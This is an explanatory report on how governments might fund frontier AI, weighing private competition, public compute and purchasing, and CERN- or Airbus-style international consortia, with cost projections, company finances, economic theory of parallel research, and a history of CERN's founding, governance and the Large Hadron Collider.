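# Private Competition or a Public Consortium: How Governments Can Fund Frontier AI

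## What is a government choosing between?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. American and Chinese companies build the leading ones. A government that wants a say in how the technology develops, or only secure access to it, has two broad options. It can leave the funding to competing companies, perhaps with some public help, or it can pool money, computing power and researchers with other states in a shared body. Most real schemes mix the two. People who favour pooling usually point to CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, or to Airbus, the European aircraft maker.

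### What a frontier system costs, and when

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) names three technical inputs to AI (data, algorithms and compute) and the people who combine them. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Engineers count it in chips, total calculations or chip-hours; a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor, the usual chip for AI work. During training, a model learns from very large amounts of text, images or other data. Its developers then refine it and put it to use, often running many copies at once. Training takes more compute than any other part of development, and for a large system it occupies thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity.

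Data and people are harder to price. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo in favour of a multinational partnership, most training data is already public, and the expensive part is the labelling and annotation that companies buy from experts. For people, the memo's example is Meta, which by late 2025 had plenty of chips and data but still seemed to struggle to reach the frontier, partly because it had too few leading researchers.

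A developer of frontier AI has to find the money for computing hardware and training before it serves any users. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025, and the leading single training run $6.6 billion, up from about $0.5 billion. (One cluster is used for many runs, so adding the two figures would count some hardware twice.) Training costs the same however many people use the model. The cost of serving users can become very large for a popular product, but it grows with the number of users, and income usually grows alongside it.

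If training costs F, and serving each of N users costs c, the cost per user is F/N + c. The first term is the problem for small countries. The training run projected for 2028, at $6.6 billion, would cost $660 per person in a country of 10 million people and about $15 per person across the European Union's roughly 450 million. This is the economic case for countries to pool their funding, but it equally supports leaving the work to a few very large companies, which spread the same fixed cost over customers worldwide.

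A state that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep spending more, because the compute that the best system requires keeps rising. It also has to fund continuous research. Abecassis and colleagues doubt that any single mid-sized economy could afford this without something like a war economy. A state content with older abilities can get them for less money over time because, as Sastry and colleagues explain, better algorithms reduce the compute that a fixed level of ability requires, and better hardware lowers the price of that compute. Such a state can often use an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run.

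### Five arrangements

A government's options for funding frontier AI differ in who pays, who decides what to build, who owns the result, and whether rivals may continue. These four differences describe the choice more precisely than "private or public" and give a range of five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who decides | Who owns the result | May rivals continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
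| Private firms alone | Investors and customers | Company managers and boards, within the law | The company | Yes |
| Private firms with public compute or purchases | Mostly investors; the state pays for some computing or signs contracts as a customer | The company, subject to conditions in the grant or contract | The company, though the state may own some of the hardware | Yes |
| Airbus-style consortium | Partner firms, with loans or share purchases from their home states | The consortium's managers, with states as lenders or shareholders | The consortium, which sells it | Yes, and the consortium competes with them |
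| CERN-style laboratory | Member states | Member states jointly, through the laboratory's governing body | The laboratory owns the facilities and shares its results | Yes |
| Exclusive laboratory | Member states | The joint body, which alone may work above a set limit | The joint body | Not above the limit |

The first two rows make up industry-led competition, in which private firms and investors decide how much to spend on frontier AI and what to spend it on. The state can still influence their decisions. It can build computing capacity for them to use, as the European Union plans to do with its AI gigafactories, very large data centres funded with public and private money. It can also buy from them. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends binding commitments by several governments to buy from one another's suppliers, which would give young companies a first large customer,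 revenue they can borrow against, and operational data.

An Airbus-style consortium is a commercial producer that firms from several countries form with state loans or shares, but people also use the term more loosely. Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) calls for an international public-private laboratory, for countries outside the United States and China, to show that AI can be a public good with open infrastructure. The proposed laboratory is closer to CERN than to an aircraft manufacturer in terms of who would own the results.

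CERN's member states finance it, and its founding treaty limits it to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", as quoted in *Towards the European strategy for particle physics*. A frontier AI laboratory would find it harder to keep a promise to share its results, since a trained model can be dangerous in a way that a physics paper seldom is. Sastry and colleagues describe several degrees of sharing. The laboratory could keep the model on its own machines and let customers in the member countries send it requests. It could give the trained parameters to licensed companies or agencies in each country, though this would require extremely strong protection against theft. Or it could publish a model's parameters where the risk looks low, perhaps once better models have overtaken it.

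Unlike the other four options, an exclusive laboratory needs someone to enforce a ban on everyone else. Compute is the obvious thing to limit. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and sellers can withhold, and a few firms dominate the key steps in making them. Sastry and colleagues also discuss chips that would start a very large job only after several parties had approved it cryptographically, though they call such mechanisms speculative and unproven.

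Some projects do not fit exactly into any one row of the table. One example is the European Future AI Lab (EFAI), which seven European states launched in Paris in early December 2026. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes a non-profit laboratory that combines publicly provided computing time with €800 million of private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and the start of operations in the second quarter of 2027. If both figures count the same money, private partners are paying for most of a laboratory that several states founded.

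### Host states and middle powers

The same option means different things to different governments. The United States and China host the leading developers, so private competition is already under way there and draws private money with or without public funding. Brookings cites an estimate that private AI investment in 2025 was nearly $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding. A host government is therefore deciding how much control to take over an existing industry. It has strong tools for this that cost it little. In June 2026, for example, a United States export-control directive required the American developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for all users until the government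 lifted the controls.

Middle powers, which Abecassis and colleagues call bridge powers, are states that have real AI resources but cannot match the United States or China alone. The memo puts about 75% of the world's AI compute in the United States, 15% in China and 5% in the European Union. For middle powers, leaving frontier AI to private competition mostly means buying from foreign companies. Abecassis and colleagues see a choice between two kinds of vulnerability. A state that adopts American or Chinese systems depends on suppliers who can copy its data, raise prices or cut it off. If it holds back to avoid this dependence, it grows weaker as others pull ahead in industry, science and defence.

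The memo then compares four options. Importing closed models costs little at first but leaves access under foreign control. Open-weight models reduce this dependence but don't end it, and they lag behind the best closed models. Backing a national champion is expensive and duplicates what neighbouring countries are building. A multinational partnership shares the cost, and the memo concludes that it is "the only viable path" to competitive models that preserves sovereignty at an affordable cost. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a table of ratings assigned by the partnership's own advocates.

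Brookings has the same worry but proposes less. It wants middle powers to pool resources for work that requires scale, including some major training runs, and to keep enough alternatives that no single supplier can dictate terms. It thinks their best opportunity is in AI for industry and critical infrastructure. Near-frontier Chinese open-weight models cost almost nothing to obtain, and Brookings believes this weakens the commercial case for building another general-purpose model. So even people who want middle powers to cooperate disagree about whether they should cooperate on a frontier laboratory.

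Pooling also carries a diplomatic risk. In August 2026 Reuters reported a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, a Washington-led partnership on AI supply chains that Japan, South Korea and the European Union have joined. According to Brookings, signatories could not, under the draft, also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. A middle-power laboratory might fall under this wording, and its members would have to consider that risk before they paid in.

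The governments in a consortium would also have to agree on who hosts the computing, who pays and who gets the jobs. European states already compete over these things. A common remedy is a fair-return rule, which gives each member contracts or jobs in proportion to its payments.

A government's position also limits which options in the range it can choose. Middle powers formally need no one's permission to set up a consortium or a CERN-style laboratory. But they cannot create an exclusive laboratory that binds the world's leading developers, because they have no power to forbid work in California or Beijing. Only the states that host those developers could do that, and they would be giving up or sharing their lead.

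### Where "CERN for AI" comes from

The phrase "CERN for AI" is older than the boom in large language models. *CERN for AI*, a list of its uses compiled by CLAIRE, a European network of AI laboratories, begins with a June 2017 summit report by the United Nations telecommunications agency. The next entry is a July 2017 *New York Times* article by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) credits as the idea's sole originator. His reasons differed from those given today. He thought university laboratories were too small and company laboratories too focused on short-term results, and he doubted that the deep-learning methods of the day would get very far. He wanted an international mission to teach machines to read, with its product to be "a public good, rather than the property of a privileged few", as the blog post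 *Gary Marcus is skeptical of AI, however...we need a new funding paradigm* (2017) quotes him.

CLAIRE adopted the comparison with CERN in 2018. Philipp Slusallek, scientific director at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, called CERN "an excellent model" for CLAIRE's proposed central hub, which would supply data and computing to laboratories across Europe.

Industry took up the idea next. In June 2021, a year after the American company OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, the German AI Association, KI Bundesverband (2021), launched its Large European AI Models initiative. It feared that American and Chinese models would soon displace other AI products and leave European firms dependent on them. Its six demands included training data that met European privacy law, a very large European computing facility, and open-source models free for all to use. The association's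 president, Jörg Bienert, said in an interview that year, "We need a European CERN for AI" (The Decoder, *Europe's €200 billion AI bet signals a new era*).

In 2023 researchers on AI governance applied the comparison with CERN to safety. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN and ITER, the international fusion experiment. Leading experts would work there to make advanced systems reliable and harder to misuse, with large computing resources and access to companies' models. Not everyone agreed with the comparison. CLAIRE's list includes a June 2023 letter to the *Financial Times* headed "Talk of a Cern for AI is just rhetoric". In February 2024 Sastry and colleagues cited seven works on the idea and described four possible jobs for such a laboratory. It could lend computing power to any large AI project, train frontier models safely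 for general benefit, apply AI to public goods such as medicine and clean energy, or study how to understand and control AI systems.

Ursula von der Leyen brought the comparison into official policy in July 2024, while seeking a second term as President of the European Commission. Her political guidelines promise a European AI Research Council to pool resources in a way "similar to the approach taken with CERN". The passage does not use the phrase "CERN for AI", but on 4 September the Center for Future Generations (2024), a Brussels think tank, announced that she had proposed to create a CERN for AI, and The Next Web's *CERN for AI may be the EU’s ‘last chance’* (2024) covered her proposal under that name the same day.

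By February 2025, The Decoder was calling the planned gigafactories "CERN-like". These are public-private data centres for companies to use, so they fall under public compute for private firms in the table above. A reader can learn very little from the slogan alone about who pays, decides or owns.

### Racing and control

Supporters of private competition and supporters of a joint laboratory disagree about two things. The first is racing dynamics, the pressure on rival developers to spend less time or effort on safety for fear of being overtaken. Supporters of a joint laboratory expect it to ease that pressure, because states that work together have less to fear from one another and can agree to stop when a danger appears. Sceptics expect the laboratory to become another competitor in the race, funded with public money.

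The second is over concentration of control, where a few firms, officials or states make the decisions about the most capable AI. One side objects to private companies making choices that could affect all of humanity. The other is more worried about a joint public body, especially an exclusive one, because if an oppressive government captured it, no rival would be left to check that government.

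## How does private competition fund frontier AI?

Most of the money comes from Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft and Meta, four American companies that build the data centres where developers train and run models. They have paid for these data centres largely out of profits from their older businesses in shopping, advertising, software and cloud computing (renting computers to other firms over the internet). After their first-quarter results in 2026, the four companies' planned capital spending for the year was about $725 billion, 77% more than the $410 billion of 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*).

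The total had hardly changed by the end of October. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds the companies' latest forecasts up to $720–740 billion: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. Microsoft had lowered its figure by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes its finance chief as saying that the company still had "demand that exceeds supply".

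These sums overstate what goes into frontier AI. Amazon's figure covers its whole business, and its cloud arm, which gets most of the money, also runs ordinary websites and databases. The equipment also ages quickly. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking gear, which generally last six years.

In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment, nearly all of the $498 billion their operations brought in, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. A year earlier, they had $144 billion left over. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares and are seeking outside money. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the *Financial Times*, puts Alphabet's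 planned sale of securities at $85 billion and Meta's at $95 billion. The build-out these companies used to fund themselves therefore depends increasingly on what investors think of it.

### From data centre to developer and back

Anthropic published a prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* describes the money moving between Anthropic and its investors. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and may add up to $15 billion; Google has invested about $23 billion and may add $20 billion. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's computing by 2036 and $114.5 billion on Google's by 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Anthropic's Claude models to their own cloud customers and keep a fee. Those sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue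 in the first half of 2026. All three companies also build or sell models that compete with Claude.

Critics call such arrangements circular because a supplier's investment comes back to it as sales. They are partly right, but money also comes from outside. Nearly 12,000 organisations now spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, and most of them have no stake in the company. The more serious worry is that if those customers cut back, the same few firms would suffer as investors, suppliers and sellers at once.

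Lenders also help fund frontier AI. In some deals, a company set up for the purpose borrows money to buy chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees much of the debt. The first deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another for $63 billion in October.

The developer then has to earn the money back. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, and over those three years its computing costs far exceeded its income. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that Anthropic earned 67 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025, but about $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

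Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to 47% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). An operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million, mainly because Anthropic had to rent extra computing at short notice and high prices.

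OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its revenue in the same quarter was $10 billion, up about 50% from the quarter before, but it had an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to investor documents cited in Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. That loss excludes $2.6 billion in share-based pay, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for it.

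Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could fund its plans from current income, so each has to raise money from investors on the strength of expected revenue. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Its backers this year include Amazon, with $50 billion, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank, with $30 billion each (Nairametrics, *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation*, 2026). Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November. It raised $81.3 billion in the largest such sale on record, plus $26 billion from a private placement with AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Several of those buyers are also its suppliers. The shares closed their first day 17% above the offer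 price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

Anthropic has promised about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That is roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. However, some of the agreements run for as long as 20 years, and only about $70 billion falls due within the next 12 months. The plan works if revenue keeps growing fast. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said early in 2026 that if a company bought enough computing for tenfold annual growth but grew only fivefold, "then you go bankrupt".

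### The case for the market

Nobody knows which methods, products or business plans will work in frontier AI. Several companies can try different ones at once, without a committee of governments having to agree on the best. Customers who dislike one supplier can go to another. This competition has already lowered prices. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic gave up about $600 million of revenue through discounts and price cuts on new models, and OpenAI has cut its own prices to win business customers.

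The lead is also hard to keep, and who holds it depends on the test. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top score, 167, on the Capabilities Index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests (Epoch AI, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). On a rival index from the firm Artificial Analysis, Astra shared first place on 7 September with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at 53 points, but by the end of the month Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. The order by revenue has been unstable too, since Anthropic's quarterly sales grew about twelvefold in a year. None of the handful of companies competing has locked the others out, but that is far from showing that a newcomer could get in.

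Investors can also change their minds quickly. OpenAI cut the target for its autumn round from at least $30 billion to $15–20 billion as doubts grew about spending on AI infrastructure. Some investors lowered their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October, after seeing some of its finances, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Public programmes are seldom reassessed so quickly. When Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its October results, shareholders rather than taxpayers bore the loss of about $500 billion in market value.

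That is a good argument, but it applies better to starting a project than to stopping one. Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of the $630 billion in computing deals that Tully examined, so it must keep paying for data centres even though an investor can sell their shares at any time.

The losses also fall on people who did not choose the risk. Anthropic could qualify for the Nasdaq-100 share index after 15 trading days, and savers whose funds track that index would then own part of the company. If enough chip loans went bad, a government might feel it had to rescue the lenders, and the public would then pay for private competition without having had any say in what the money bought.

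### What markets get wrong

Economists have long objected that if research is left to competing firms, they will do too little of it and duplicate too much of each other's work.

The economist Richard Nelson argued in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) that private firms spend too little on basic research. A firm pays for research only as long as its own expected gain covers the cost. But the results of basic research often turn out to be useful to competitors or other industries that did not pay for it. The firm ignores these benefits, which economists call spillovers, so it turns down projects that would be worth the money to society as a whole.

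Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) predicted that private firms would do too little research, especially basic research. Once a discovery exists, sharing it costs almost nothing, so society gains most if everyone can use it for free. But if discoveries were free, nobody would pay to make them. Discoveries are also hard to sell even at a fair price, because a buyer can't judge what one is worth before seeing it, and has no need to buy it afterward.

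A frontier AI developer that finds a cheaper way to train its models can profit from it for a while, even if rivals work it out later. But if it finds a reliable way to tell whether any model is deceiving its users, it collects only a small part of the value, because the method also helps every competitor, every regulator and the public. Companies do fund some research of this sort, since customers prefer models they can trust. If Nelson's argument is right, they'll probably fund only the part that improves their own products, even without pressure to cut safety work to keep up with rivals.

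Work on patent races raises the opposite objection. Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) models firms competing for a single discovery, where the first to make it takes the whole reward. A firm that spends more can expect to succeed sooner. When deciding how much to spend, each firm counts the full prize as its gain from winning. It ignores the possibility that a rival might have made the same discovery a little later, in which case society gains only from having it sooner. Each firm therefore spends more than is best for society, and if anyone may enter, too many firms do.

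In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen tried to measure whether the spillovers from corporate research outweigh the duplication, using data on American companies from the 1980s and 1990s. They measured how close each pair of firms was in technology, where one may learn from the other, and in products, where one may take the other's customers. They estimated that an extra dollar of research returned 55% to society and 21% to the firm that spent it. The firm's return already includes what it wins at its rivals' expense, so on average spillovers outweighed duplication and firms did too little research. These averages cover many industries a generation ago, and frontier AI, where a few firms spend enormous sums on similar systems, may be an exception.

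### Five attempts or one

Suppose five companies independently try to solve a problem, each with a 30% chance of success. The chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 83%. If governments spent the same money on a single attempt, they would have to raise its chance of success from 30% to 83% to match that. They might manage this if the main obstacle is a shortage of computing power, but probably not if nobody knows which method works, because an attempt that uses the wrong method fails even with a larger budget.

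The result depends heavily on the words "no attempt affects another".

| Five attempts | Assumption | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each has a 30% chance | 83% |
| Exact copies | All succeed or all fail, with a 30% chance | 30% |
| Shared premise | Half the time a common assumption is wrong and all fail; otherwise each has a 60% chance | 49% |
| Underfunded | Each is too small to have more than a 5% chance | 23% |

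The case in which every company relies on the same premise is probably closest to the situation of the leading developers. Each company's own chance of success is still 30% (half of 60%), so a company looking only at its own odds would see no difference. But the chance that at least one succeeds can't exceed 50%, however many join. A sixth company relying on the same premise would add 0.3 percentage points to that chance, while a sixth with the same 30% chance but an unrelated idea would add 15. If private firms are making similar bets, a government would therefore do far more good by funding a different approach than by funding another copy, whoever runs the project.

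There is reason to think the bets are similar. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, Amazon and Nvidia have invested in both companies, and the same few cloud providers and chipmakers supply most of the field. All the leading developers train very large models and expect more computing power to improve them. But they build different things on top of those models, and secrecy limits how closely they can copy one another. The true figure for the private race is therefore presumably between 30% and 83%, though nobody has measured it.

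Underfunding is more of a problem for middle powers. If one pooled attempt has a 30% chance of success, five small attempts do worse in total when each has less than about a 7% chance. If success requires a minimum size that none of the five can reach alone, only pooling gives them any chance. A company or national programme in a mid-sized country may well be in this position, unlike American companies that can raise $100 billion in a month.

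The same example shows how a race can waste money. Suppose the prize is worth $100 billion and goes to one of the companies that succeed, each with an equal chance. A fifth company that enters would win $16.6 billion on average, which is a fifth of 83% of the prize. But its entry raises the chance that any company succeeds only from 76% to 83%, which is worth $7.2 billion. If its attempt costs $10 billion, the company will enter even though society loses on average.

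Spillovers can make duplicate attempts worthwhile. If a success is worth $300 billion to society but the winner still collects only $100 billion, the fifth attempt adds $21.6 billion of value, well above its $10 billion cost. At a cost of $18 billion, it would still benefit society, but no company would make it. Companies go from making too many attempts to making too few when society gains more than about 2.3 times what the winner can keep. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only about 2% of the value of technological advances in the United States between 1948 and 2001. If frontier AI were similar, duplicated effort would be a minor concern. If it instead mostly moves profits from one technology company to another, or does serious harm, the extra attempts would not be worth their cost to society.

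The example also leaves out a point in favor of each side. Frontier AI has no single prize, since OpenAI and Anthropic both sell their models and customers gain from having the choice. And a pooled budget can fund more than one attempt. As Nelson described in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961), a sponsor can start several teams on the same problem, use cheap early tests to see which is doing well, and only then pay for the expensive stage. A consortium could do this with small training runs, but it would have to close the losing teams, and under a fair-return rule the members hosting them would expect something in exchange.

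### What the state still does

A government that leaves the funding to companies still has considerable influence over them, partly because it is a customer. In July 2025 the American defence department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which has since merged into SpaceX. Even the full $200 million is a minor sum, about 1% of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026.

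Losing the government's approval can matter more than losing the contract. In February 2026 the administration declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March. A judge in California ruled for the company, while a judge in Washington ruled for the government in a separate, narrower case. Both sides are appealing.

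US export controls affect who can compete at all. The Commerce Department has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The June 2026 directive that led Anthropic to suspend two of its models showed that the US government can also restrict finished products.

A data centre also needs land, planning consent and a grid connection, and state and local authorities control much of this. The federal government has mostly used its own powers to speed up permitting. A presidential order of July 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, directed agencies to simplify environmental reviews and open federal land to large projects, including those with at least $500 million of committed investment.

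The main federal step on AI safety in autumn 2026 was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An external auditor could still find problems a company would rather not look for. How useful the audit is depends on who chooses the auditor, who sees the findings and what happens to a company that ignores them.

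Trump had said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). An overseer can question a company and embarrass it publicly, but without a law behind the accord, he cannot use it to force the company to stop a training run.

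The signing has not visibly affected investment, and controls, audits and board committees would not by themselves limit it. A month later, Amazon and Alphabet told investors to expect considerably higher capital spending in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks the four big spenders will probably spend a combined $1 trillion next year unless the industry seriously slows its pace. SpaceX, which now owns one of the signatories, plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, up from about $88 billion this year.

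## How do CERN and Airbus work?

The American government can put pressure on frontier AI companies because they already exist and work under its laws. The leading particle physics laboratories after the Second World War were American, as were the leading airliner manufacturers two decades later, so European governments pooled their money in both fields. CERN makes its results freely available, while Airbus sells aircraft for profit.

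### The founding of CERN

At a cultural conference in Lausanne in December 1949, a French official read out a message from the physicist Louis de Broglie proposing a laboratory shared by several countries. Six months later, the American physicist Isidor Rabi presented UNESCO with a resolution supporting regional laboratories. Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* reprints both texts. Eleven states signed a provisional agreement in February 1952, and twelve approved CERN's founding convention in July 1953. The conference record on Overheid.nl, a Dutch government site, lists Britain, France, West Germany and Italy among the twelve, as well as smaller states such as Denmark and Greece. The convention came into force in September 1954.

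CERN (2017) says its original aims were to restore Europe's scientific standing and get its states to work together peacefully. The blogger Seifert, who wants a CERN for AI, describes more mixed motives, in an account that he labels "~propaganda" and bases partly on inference. He thinks the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi did most of the organising. Amaldi wanted to stop talented Europeans leaving for America and to keep research free of military secrecy. France, in his account, was anxious about its decline in physics and also had nuclear ambitions. Niels Bohr, who had his own Nordic plan, doubted that such a large project was feasible, and the British wondered what else the money could buy.

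According to Seifert, the United States wanted a stable western Europe that included West Germany. A big laboratory without reactors suited it because European physicists would be busy with work that helped American science and did little for anyone's weapons programme. This claim matters a good deal for the comparison with AI, but it is hard to check because Seifert lists his sources together and doesn't tie them to individual claims.

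### Who pays and who votes

Each CERN member pays in proportion to its national income. Under the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), CERN's governing Council sets each state's share every three years, using its average net national income over the latest three years for which statistics are available. A state with 5% of the members' combined income therefore pays 5% of the budget. The Council may cap the largest share, and it may lower a state's bill in special circumstances, such as low income per person. A state that joins late also pays towards equipment the older members have already bought.

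CERN's convention has no fair-return rule, and a member state's contributions do not entitle it to a fixed share of the work. CERN's purchasing rules do give some help to bidders from members that have won few contracts.

Every CERN member state has one vote, however much it contributes. Members pass a budget with two-thirds of the states voting, approve a major new programme with two-thirds of all members, and admit a new member only by unanimous agreement. CERN now has 25 members, so 17 votes are enough to pass a budget if all of them vote. Germany, Britain, France and Italy contribute roughly 60% of the money but have only four votes, so the other members could in theory outvote them.

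They would be unwise to try, because members can leave. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983. A state can also stay out of a particular programme, in which case it doesn't pay for that programme and has no general right to vote on it. A member that owes more than about two years of contributions loses its vote altogether, unless the Council decides that the arrears were beyond its control.

CERN's members contribute about 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year, or roughly $1.5 billion. CERN employs around 2,600 staff, who are not allowed to take instructions from any government. More than 10,000 visiting scientists also use its machines, and their home universities and institutes pay their salaries.

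CERN's convention bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them available. CERN has gone further over the years with open-source software, open-access publishing and a public data portal, as the Geneva Internet Platform describes. But the ban on military work covers only what CERN itself does, so anyone, including an army, may use what it publishes. Members may also withhold information if they think sharing it would harm their own security.

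### Building the Large Hadron Collider

CERN's best-known machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), sends protons round a 27-kilometre tunnel and smashes them together so that physicists can study the resulting particles. CERN saved money by reusing a tunnel dug for an earlier accelerator, but its members still struggled to agree on the project. In June 1994, 17 of the 19 member states voted for the LHC, but Germany and Britain held out until France and Switzerland, which host the site, agreed to pay extra. CERN's Council approved the project that December. Several non-members later joined in, including the United States, which contributed $531 million.

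The accelerator cost CERN nearly 5 billion francs, and research institutes around the world paid for most of the detectors. In 2001 CERN told its members that costs were running several hundred million francs over plan. It cut other work, spread the payments over more years and borrowed €300 million from the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's lending arm. The first protons circulated in September 2008. Nine days later a faulty electrical connection wrecked some of the magnets, and repairs took more than a year. In July 2012, almost 18 years after the Council approved the accelerator, CERN announced that it had discovered the Higgs boson, the particle it had built the machine to look for.

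### Does the CERN comparison hold for AI?

Hoos and Irgens are the chair and deputy chair of CAIRNE, the European AI research network formerly called CLAIRE. They attribute CERN's success to six features and think the same model would suit AI. Some of these features transfer to AI better than others.

| CERN's feature, according to Hoos and Irgens | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|
| An international treaty gives it legitimacy and financial stability | Yes, though CERN took nearly five years to get from de Broglie's message to a treaty in force |
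| It is independent of industry, single states and the European Commission, and takes only public money | Partly. A treaty can keep out private funders, but the laboratory would still depend on a few companies for chips and would recruit from the same people they do |
| Each member appoints one scientific and one political delegate | Yes. Nothing about AI prevents this |
| Funding is large, stable and long-term | Partly. A treaty can help with stability, but the sums at the frontier are far larger |
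| Talent, money and equipment are in one place | Mostly. Researchers gain from working together, although the computers can be elsewhere |
| Scientists come from all the members and later take their knowledge home | Only for work the laboratory is willing to share. The same exchange would spread secrets |

Money is a bigger obstacle than the table suggests. The $20.6 billion computing cluster that Abecassis and colleagues project for 2028 would cost nearly 14 times CERN's annual budget, and the $6.6 billion training run would cost more than the LHC accelerator did. CERN's members have funded it for decades, as Hoos and Irgens point out, but they have never had to raise sums this large.

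AI hardware and models also lose their value much faster than CERN's equipment. CERN approved the LHC in 1994 and plans to use it into the 2040s, with upgrades. AI servers generally last about six years, and a leading model may be overtaken within months. The LHC started late but could still find the Higgs boson. If an AI laboratory finished a model three years late, people could probably already download a better one for free.

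CERN did have rivals. Fermilab, near Chicago, was searching for the Higgs boson with its own accelerator and might have found it first. CERN would have lost prestige by coming second, but its member countries would still have learned the physics, because Fermilab published its results too. No company could sell the Higgs boson or use it to win business from a European firm. A frontier AI laboratory, by contrast, would be working on something that companies already sell for billions of dollars a quarter, and those companies don't publish their best methods.

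The same difference affects openness. CERN could promise in 1953 to publish everything because its results had no immediate market or military use. A frontier model has both, apart from the danger of releasing it. If the laboratory publishes its model, rivals get for free what the members paid for. If it keeps the model secret, it gives up the openness that people admire about CERN. A laboratory that worked only on understanding and testing AI systems could publish much more, and CERN would be a better comparison for it.

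CERN is good evidence that states can share research with little strategic value, but much weaker evidence that they would share the technology on which their independence depends. Hoos and Irgens write that CERN's twelve founding states needed to master nuclear physics and atomic technology to be independent, just as Europe now needs to master AI. But CERN built no reactors and did no military work. France and Britain developed their nuclear power and weapons in national programmes, and if Seifert is right, the United States backed CERN partly because it left those things out.

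Other supporters of a CERN for AI accept that the model needs adapting. The Centre for Future Generations writes that the research structure "cannot be a copy-paste" and takes ideas from American-style research agencies. A project published by BlueDot Impact tries to identify which mechanisms made CERN successful, and warns that the comparison can make people wrongly believe they know how to build such an institution.

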